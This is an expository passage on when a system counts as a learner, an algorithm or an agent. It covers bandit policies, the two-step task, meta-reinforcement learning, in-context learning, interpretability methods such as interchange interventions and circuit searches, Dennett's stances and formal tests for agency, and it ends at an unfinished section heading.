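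*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) offers a way to define stopping without a basis. On one of its two definitions, an agent with finitely many internal states has converged when the smallest number of states needed to describe its future behaviour can no longer decrease. Win-stay, lose-shift always needs two states, one for each arm it might pull next, so it has converged from the start. This favours describing it as a fixed policy. However, the number of states needed is a whole number that can fall but not rise, so every finite machine eventually converges in this sense. The definition does not depend on a basis, but it also means that no real computer learns forever. (The other definition is based on performance.)

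### Habits that look like planning

Experimental psychologists face a related problem when they test whether an animal plans. *Model-based* learners learn where each action leads and use this knowledge to work out what to do. *Model-free* learners only track how much reward each action has brought.

The *two-step task* is meant to distinguish model-free learners from planners. In a simplified version, the subject chooses action A or action B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but on 20 per cent of trials each action leads to the other state. One state gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Suppose the subject chooses A, unexpectedly arrives at b and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b.

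*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulates two agents that pass this test without planning. The *reward-as-cue* agent uses the result of the last trial as a cue for its next choice. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or a failure in b, and B after a reward in b or a failure in a. It can then follow this rule, which is win-stay, lose-shift applied to the states instead of the arms, as a fixed habit. It chooses B after an unexpected reward in b, as a planner would, but it never predicts where B will lead.

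This habit also gets rewards fairly often. Except when the states have just swapped, the last result points to the better state four times in five, so the agent chooses the better action on 80 per cent of trials. It then arrives at the better state 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and gets a reward on about 61 per cent of trials (0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2). In the simulations, a simple model-free learner with the best settings got a reward on 59.4 per cent of trials and a planner on 64.9 per cent.

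The *latent-state* agent is harder to tell from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that state a is currently the better one, and a fixed rule selects an action based on this estimate. With the best settings, its rewards did not differ significantly from the planner's. The influence of each past trial on its choices also faded gradually, in a similar way to the planner's, whereas only the last trial affects the reward-as-cue agent. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the latent-state agent from the planner by fitting models of both to their choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 simulated trials for each agent. People usually complete about 200 trials, and they may mix strategies.

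In these experiments, the difficulty is underdetermination. The latent-state agent and the planner follow slightly different policies, so they can be distinguished with enough data. More data would not help with the bandit agent, because both descriptions of it specify exactly the same policy. The latent-state agent also has this second kind of ambiguity. It never stops learning if the basis contains only "choose A" and "choose B", but it has nothing left to learn if the basis contains policies that already use the running estimate.

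Akam and colleagues suggest making fixed habits harder to use by occasionally reversing where the actions lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment that does this. A reward in state a then no longer reliably signals that the subject should choose A, since B may have become the usual route to a. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes a dataset in which 17 mice completed 230,237 trials of this version. The reversals do not rule out a habit altogether. A subject that tracked both which state was better and where the actions currently led could still learn a more complicated habit, a fixed rule with four cases.

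Training can also turn planning into something more like a habit. A demanding second task normally disrupts people's planning, but after extensive practice on the two-step task, their choices still look like planning even with the second task added. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a fixed latent-state rule.

### Networks that adapt with frozen weights

Some neural networks acquire strategies like these through training. A *recurrent network* feeds some of its activity from each step back into itself at the next step, so its *activations*, the current values of its units, can carry information about earlier events. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits. Each bandit had its own randomly chosen reward probabilities, and the network had 100 pulls on it. Before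 each pull, the network received its last action, the last reward and the pull number.

The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new bandits. Networks from the best five of 100 training configurations lost less reward on average than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for balancing trying both arms against pulling the better one. The networks did worse than Gittins indices, which Wang and colleagues treat as optimal for this task. When the researchers removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance, so the adaptation depended on the results of the pulls.

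Wang and colleagues describe the trained network as running a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own, separate from the one that set its weights. They also write that after training "the agent's policy is fixed". Both are correct, relative to different bases. Let θ be the weights and z the activations. After each pull, the network computes

z′ = F(z, new inputs; θ),

and z′ and θ determine the probabilities of the next action. If the basis contains a policy for every setting of θ, the frozen network is one of these policies and has no more switching to do. Alternatively, each value of z gives a policy that always chooses between the arms with the same probabilities. Relative to a basis of these policies, F is a learning rule, and it selects a new policy after every pull.

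Abel and colleagues' appeal to designers doesn't settle the question here, because the designers both chose the weights and wanted the activations to adapt. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, RL², as combining slow learning in the weights with fast adaptation in the activations, even though there is only one network. But *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) uses similar training and says its networks "do not adapt *per se*, but embed a fixed policy". Yet one part of that system detects from past actions and rewards when the situation has changed, which many people would call learning.

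Calling slow changes "learning" and fast ones "memory" requires an arbitrary cut-off. The agent in *METTA* (2026) has one memory that works within an episode of a task, another that gathers information across episodes, and weights that change slowly during training. Changes in the second memory could be called either fast or slow. For a particular network, it is clearer to ask whether its weights are changing and whether its behaviour improves with experience. The weights of Wang's frozen networks do not change, but their behaviour does improve with experience, since they could not have beaten the standard methods without using information gained about each bandit.

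Large language models raise the same issue. They can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt while their weights remain fixed, an ability known as *in-context learning*. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that one can redescribe this as a change of weights. Their basic result concerns an attention layer, which combines information from the prompt, followed by a feedforward network whose first step multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Suppose that for a question x the attention layer outputs A(x) without the examples and A(C, x) with them. The output with the examples is the same as it would be without them if we changed W by

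ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Suppose the quantities are single numbers, with W = 2, A(x) = 3 and A(C, x) = 4. The examples change the product from 6 to 8. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2/3, and (2 + 2/3) × 3 is also 8. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to other positions in the prompt and to more realistic networks, and tests it on simple regression problems.

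The model does not actually update its weights, and Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never carries out this second computation. The equivalent change, ΔW, also depends on the question. If another question gave 1 without the examples and 4 with them, ΔW would have to be 6 instead of 2/3. Ordinary training, by contrast, stores one change and applies it to every later question. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any series of changes if one may choose the error that each step reduces. The equivalence holds even for untrained weights. Like the theorem about bases, it shows only that the process can be described as learning.

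They have better evidence in a simplified case. When a linear attention layer has specially chosen weights, the implied change is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared errors for the examples, so the redescription identifies the task on which the model improves.

### Moving the boundary

All these descriptions assume we know where the agent ends and its environment begins. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that several standard measures in reinforcement learning depend on where we draw this boundary. For example, programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. We can treat the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last one, and the program does the same thing either way.

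Jiang's simplest example has two situations that occur equally often and only one possible action. The situations could be a red light and a green light, where the action gives a reward of 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green. The learner sees the light through a colour-blind camera, so it has a single estimate of the reward, 0.5.

If the camera is part of the agent, the environment has two situations with true values of 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both. If the camera is part of the environment, the agent faces one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. Jiang expresses this difference using the *Bellman error*. For an estimate f of the value of taking action a in situation s, this is the gap between f(s, a) and the expected value of

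r + γ max f(s′, a′),

which is the next reward r plus the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, discounted by a factor γ. The game with the light ends after one step, so the Bellman error is just the gap between the estimate and the expected reward. Its average square is 0.25 on the first boundary and 0 on the second.

The boundary also changes what a standard theorem can guarantee about the learner. The learner's average reward is 0.5 in both cases, but with unlimited data the theorem guarantees at least 0.5 on the second boundary and only at least −0.5 on the first. The guarantee of −0.5 is useless because no reward is below 0.

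Suppose there is also a second action that gives a reward of 1 when the light is green and nothing when it is red. If the camera is part of the agent, the best policy matches the action to the colour and always gets 1, so the learner is far from optimal. If the camera is part of the environment, no policy can average more than 0.5, and the learner has nothing to improve. Jiang lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that depend on the boundary. The average reward of a given policy does not depend on the boundary, and neither does the behaviour of many learning algorithms once the set of estimates they can use is fixed.

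Whether a system counts as a learner or a fixed policy can also depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a machine plays win-stay, lose-shift by writing the next arm on a notepad. If the notepad is part of the agent, the agent's memory changes after each loss. If the notepad is part of the environment, the agent always follows the same rule, "pull the arm written on the pad", and needs no memory. Choosing a boundary is therefore one way to decide which changes count as the agent's own. We make a similar choice when we judge whether something is an agent at all.

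### From behaviour to mechanism

The theorem about bases covers only behaviour. Abel and colleagues contrast their definition of an agent with mechanistic ones, and claim only that we can understand every agent *as if* it were searching a basis. They compare this to the economist Milton Friedman's use of "as if". For Friedman, a model that treats firms as maximising profits can be good if it predicts well, even if no firm does the calculation. If we care what goes on inside a system, its mechanism may give us a reason to choose one basis over another.

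A learner might store an estimate of how often each of two arms wins, adjust the estimate after every pull and choose the arm with the higher one. A table listing the arm the learner would choose after every possible sequence of wins and losses would give the same behaviour. For 100 pulls, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), while the learner stores only two numbers. The two machines would also respond differently to tampering. Swapping the learner's estimates would make it choose the other arm until enough new results had corrected them, while changing one entry in the table would affect its response to only one sequence.

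The natural basis for this learner has one policy for each pair of estimates, and the part that adjusts the estimates carries out the learning rule. The basis in the theorem's proof has no such match in the machine, since no part of the machine checks whether the current history's number is odd or even. We can exclude contrived bases by requiring the policies and the switching between them to correspond to physical parts and processes, much as Chalmers excludes contrived readings of a rock by requiring separate parts.

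But this requirement does not settle every case. The push-button lamp has only one changing part, and both descriptions correctly predict what happens if someone presses the button by hand. Wang's networks store weights and activations in physically identifiable places, so locating them does not tell us which to treat as the policy. Inspecting a network can show what its activations track, but we still have to decide whether tracking it counts as learning.

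One could also count a system as learning only if its performance improves, which Abel and colleagues do not require of their learning rules. Suppose one arm pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. From the second pull on, win-stay, lose-shift has an 80 per cent chance of pulling the better arm, because it stays after 80 per cent of pulls on the better arm and switches after 80 per cent of pulls on the worse one. If the better arm is equally likely to be on either side, the average chance of choosing it rises from 50 to 80 per cent after one pull and stays there. On this test, the lamp learns once and then stops, while the learner with two estimates can keep improving as evidence accumulates. The test depends on treating a payout as a success, which is reasonable for a gambling machine but may be disputed for a system whose goals are in question.

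## Can inspecting the mechanism identify the algorithm?

Artificial neural networks offer the best test of whether complete knowledge of a mechanism would be enough to identify the algorithm it runs. Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain's activity, but anyone with a copy of a network can read every value inside it, change any of them and run it again. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use such experiments to work out which algorithms networks have learned in training.

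### Swapping states between runs

Suppose a task presents two pairs of items, and the correct answer is true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A network might solve this by checking each pair for a match and then comparing the two results. If so, some part of the network stores the result for the first pair, and copying that part's values from one run into another should have a predictable effect.

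| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | yes | no | false |
| D, E, F, F | no | yes | false |
| A, A, B, C, with the first pair's result copied from the other run | no | no | true |

Both ordinary runs give false, but the algorithm predicts true after the copying. If the network's answer also changes to true, that supports the hypothesis. Researchers call this kind of copying an *interchange intervention*. The *intervention accuracy* is the percentage of interventions that have the predicted result, and it measures how well the algorithm fits.

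An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables meets the following condition. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This extends the simple mapping account's condition to what would happen if someone altered the system's states.

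Networks often spread a variable across many units, so researchers first redescribe each layer with a reversible function φ, called an *alignment map*. Suppose a layer has two units with the values (3, 1), and φ redescribes them by their sum and difference, (4, 2). On another input, the values are (5, 5), which φ turns into (10, 0). To replace only the first input's sum with the second's, we combine the sum of 10 with the difference of 2 and convert back, which gives (6, 4). The network then computes its remaining layers from these new values.

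### What an unrestricted map can do

This test excludes very little if φ can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes every intervention turn out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

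- one could list all the possible inputs, as one can with strings of text;
- different inputs always leave a layer in different states;
- for every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer leads to that answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer;
- the network already gives the right answers.

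The proof constructs the map layer by layer. For a layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, it goes roughly as follows.

1. A single number with unlimited decimal places can serve as a code for the layer's whole state. The map redescribes the layer so that each of its new coordinates is a code of this kind. One can then look up the value of any of the algorithm's variables from one coordinate.
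2. An intervention replaces a coordinate with its value from another run. This can produce a combination that no ordinary run produces, just as neither run in the sum-and-difference example produced (6, 4).
3. We are free to decide which state of the layer such a combination stands for. The proof chooses an unused state from which the network goes on to give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

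So the map contains the algorithm's output under every intervention. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each possible output.

Unlike Putnam's mapping of the rock, this map also holds in counterfactual cases, as Chalmers required. The result is still trivial because the map is unconstrained. The theorem is closest to Putnam's narrower claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour.

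The proof also resembles Chalmers's machine in which every part records the state of all the parts. That machine's records would become too large for the universe to hold. The proof fits each record into one number, but only by allowing unlimited decimal places, which no real computer can store. Chalmers's requirement that the parts be separate would rule out this construction too.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

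Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps in practice, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. They compared three kinds of map. Identity maps leave the units as they are, linear maps can only rotate or reflect a layer's values, and non-linear maps are reversible neural networks. For the matching task, they fitted the maps using 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

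The network for this task had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which suggests that the third layer no longer keeps the results of the two checks in an easily separable form. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer gave evidence of where in the network the computation happens.

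As a control, the researchers used untrained networks with random weights, which could not perform the task. With the most complex map, intervention accuracy on these networks still exceeded 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

One algorithm, which stores the first item itself instead of whether that item matches the second, did not fit even the trained network. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map was probably too small, since it reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them.

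The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After text such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of all four sizes.

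These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already performs the task. An untrained model has not learned to work out who receives the coin, so the map must have supplied what the model lacked. Another control supports this explanation. When the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, a non-linear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one fairly well.

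### Limits on the map

One could therefore require a map to work on new kinds of input, which can be tested. A map that fails on unfamiliar names has probably memorised the familiar ones. But this requirement is more useful for exposing false claims about untrained networks than for choosing between algorithms for a trained one.

Sutter and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment with known answers. The task was to compute (a AND b) OR (b AND c), where a, b and c are each true if a certain pair of items matches. The formula b AND (a OR c) is true in the same cases but has different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's there. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

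| Formula the network was trained to use | Kind of map | Fit of (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | Fit of b AND (a OR c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | linear | nearly perfect | about 75% |
| (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | non-linear | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| b AND (a OR c) | linear | about 65% | nearly perfect |
| b AND (a OR c) | non-linear | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

The non-linear maps worked on new inputs and still could not tell which formula a network had learned. The linear maps could.

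This is good evidence for linear maps, but the experiment favoured them. Training had placed each intermediate result in chosen units, where even an identity map would recover it. Ordinary training does not do this, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they too may learn part of the task themselves.

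A physical reason to prefer linear maps is that units typically begin by taking a weighted sum of the values they receive, so the next layer can directly use whatever a linear map can isolate. Dewhurst similarly suggests counting only the differences that a device's own processors can detect. However, several layers together can decode information that one layer cannot.

How a network encodes a variable is a factual question. If there is independent evidence that the encoding is linear, restricting the maps to linear ones helps find the algorithm. Without such evidence, the restriction is a convention. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

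A more flexible approach is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. One- and two-layer maps fitted perfectly only later in training. The complexity a map needs is therefore a property of the network, at least relative to a way of measuring complexity, and it changes as the network learns. But researchers still have to decide how much complexity to allow. Interpretability researchers faced the same question about *probes*, which are models trained to predict a variable from a network's states, and never settled it, according to Sutter and colleagues.

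### Many circuits in one small network

Even identity maps, which treat each unit as a separate part, do not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The researchers looked for the network's algorithm in two ways.

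- They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 in all.
- They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved as each algorithm predicted under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

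The counts exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so ambiguity of labelling does not explain them. Part of the explanation is the ambiguity of grouping seen in the three-level gate P. A unit that adds its two inputs has the value 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, the unit is an OR gate, and if we draw it between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate. A later unit can rule out one of these lines if it responds differently to values that the line groups together, but often it doesn't.

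The explanations disagree about the algorithm less than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and they count a circuit with an extra, harmless unit as a new circuit. A circuit may also compute XOR on its own without the whole network relying on it. But the two candidate algorithms both passed a test with interventions, and the researchers could already inspect every value in the network. More measurements of the same kind would not help, so this is more than ordinary underdetermination. Either the network implements both algorithms, or the criteria for implementation are incomplete.

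Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such fit, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search left out the largest circuits.

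But networks with three units per layer had fewer interpretations when they had to compute several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. A large network with a demanding task might therefore be less ambiguous than its size would imply, but nobody can check every circuit in a network that large. Méloux and colleagues examined a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right answers.

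In these experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A more promising requirement is that an explanation account for all the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving any out. If a unit outside the proposed circuit affects the answer, the explanation is incomplete. This requirement could eliminate many circuits, but it would not determine which cut-off to use for a unit that has two acceptable ones.

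Another reply is that we do not need a single explanation. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different starting points. Whether an explanation predicts well is a fact, but on this view we choose among equally successful explanations for convenience. Like pluralism about logic gates, this view suits engineers better than computational functionalists.

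### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

We can ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding the one correct interpretation of each. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers estimate equivalence from samples because nobody can examine every possible network. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect how it performs the task, then check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Two sets of states are similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If a network's own variants are always closer, the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, the score is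 1, because the states then give no sign that the two networks work differently.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different networks. Networks made from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks made from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

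They also compared Pythia with GPT-2, another family of language models, on identifying who receives an object. Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to learn how one with 2.8 billion performs the task.

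The experiment with hand-written programs shows that the score can detect a real difference between algorithms. But the score depends on the choice of a linear measure of similarity, and making the variants requires already knowing which components are irrelevant, which is hard to establish when many circuits fit equally well. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that definitions without one had absurd consequences.

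Their idea of equivalence removes the ambiguity of labelling but not the ambiguity of grouping. If we may swap 0 and 1, every device that implements AND also implements OR, so the two count as one interpretation. XOR and OR are not equivalent, because an ordinary two-level XOR gate cannot be read as OR however we label it, yet the three-level gate that Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe fits both.

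Equivalence also depends on limiting which alignment maps are allowed. If any map were allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues would imply that every network meeting the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task that fits in the network. Sorting and counting would then be equivalent for all networks large enough to hold both.

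## Is agency a fact about the system or about its description?

A network might check a list by sorting or by counting, and both descriptions explain how it gets its answer. We can also describe a system only by what it is trying to achieve, without the mechanism. A thermostat, for example, can be described as a switch that closes when the temperature drops, or as something that tries to keep a room warm. Only the second description treats it as an agent in the fuller sense, a system that pursues goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anything in the thermostat makes that description true or false.

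### Stances and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called *stances*. To predict a chess computer's next move from the *physical stance*, one uses physics to trace the currents in its circuits. From the *design stance*, one assumes it works as its designers intended and works out the move from its program. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and looks for the best move. Each stance takes less work than the one before but can also go wrong in a new way. A prediction from the design stance can fail if the machine has a fault, and one from the intentional stance can also fail if the machine plays badly.

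Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a criterion for whether a convenient way of predicting describes something real. By this criterion, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If nine dots break the pattern, a description can state the pattern and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify each exception, so the description takes 90 bits plus a short rule. If there is so much random noise that no description is shorter than the list, the pattern no longer exists.

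Dennett's more complicated case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Mathematicians have proved that one can build a universal computer in this grid, and therefore also a chess player. To predict the player's next move from the rule for cells alone, someone would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognised it as a chess player, and knew which cells stood for which moves, could look for a good move instead. Dennett thinks people's beliefs and desires are real in the same way as this chess player.

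The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett replied that many small processes could produce orderly behaviour without any such structures. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, he also argued, in answer to Robert Nozick, that even an extraterrestrial who could compute the physical causes of our behaviour would miss something real if it never adopted the higher stances.

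On this view, patterns really exist, but an observer may have several to choose from. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her behaviour well enough to make money betting on it, but their predictions sometimes differ, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales always agree once converted, like two labellings of a gate, while Brown and Jones make different predictions. He also imagines two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and he thinks there is no answer to which Turing machine it really is.

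Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion meant to support a stronger realism. A system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This is a version of the preference for short mappings, so it helps exclude Putnam's rock, but it gives little guidance when two translations are almost equally short.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that gives a system's outputs directly from its past inputs and outputs. Describing the system as an *agent* instead means stating a utility function, which scores what happens, and assuming that the system usually chooses an action with the highest expected total score. Every system can be described in both ways, so the calculation compares how well each kind of description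 accounts for its behaviour.

A thrown stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and the agent description ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go". On this approach, a system can be an agent without planning.

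To compare the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues average over many possible devices and many possible agents. If y is the sequence of outputs, x is the sequence of inputs and w_d is the prior weight of device d, the devices together give the outputs the probability

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x).

M_g is the corresponding average over agents with different goals. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

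P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)].

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter can choose its path. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible deterministic devices. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents can occasionally deviate from their rules.

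The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | more than 0.999 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | more than 0.999 |
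| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the gap of 6.85 means that the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times more probable if the triangle is an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned at every wall, the probability that it was a device rounded to 1. A simple rule for turning explains the path of the triangle that turned at every wall better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls".

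For the random steps, the 92 per cent probability of a device means only that the agents explain the path slightly worse than the devices do. It does not show that any device explains the path well, because a description that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either average.

For the path with a change of goal, the result depends on what counts as an agent. If agents can switch goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent score rises to 92.14, and the odds become about a trillion to one in favour of a device. More observation of the same path could not settle whether to allow switching.

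### An agent inside every device

A more general difficulty, which the small grid doesn't show, appears when we consider every computable device. A natural prior gives a device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. One of these programs is an *interpreter*, which takes any goal as data and computes what an agent with that goal would do. We can then redescribe any agent as a device by writing the interpreter followed by the agent's goal.

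If the interpreter has k bits, the redescription costs at most k extra bits, whatever the goal and however long the behaviour continues. This implies that

M_d ≥ 2^−k M_g, and therefore P(agent) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−k).

An interpreter of 10 bits would cap the probability that the system is an agent at about 0.999. A realistic interpreter would be much longer and would put the cap much closer to 1, but evidence could still never favour the agent description by more than a fixed factor. The length of a translator between two programming languages limits differences in Kolmogorov complexity in the same way.

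Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalises devices for the time they take to compute. A device that plans its moves then gets a large penalty, but the agent description gets none for its planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice, so that a goal of length ℓ has a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ.

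This correction is reasonable, but nothing about the system requires it. They accept this dependence, calling the probability of agency "subjective" because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. The definition gives a determinate answer once someone has chosen the possible goals, the possible devices and their weights. Where the two descriptions differ greatly, most sensible choices will give the same answer, but for a thermostat, small changes to those choices could reverse it.

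### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to this approach. First, the behaviour of a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice is too short for any description to compress. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be ideal for some goal. Their example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock may not be a problem for Orseau and colleagues, since "it stays where it is" is at least as simple a description as "it wants to block the pipe", but the objection applies to more complicated cases of accidental success.

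"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A company that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In a small example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

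| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right |

A mouse that changes its choice as predicted in the table is an agent on this definition. Further experiments can separate what it seeks from the means it uses. If the researchers make the cheese appear wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position matters only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

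### The thermostat and its designers

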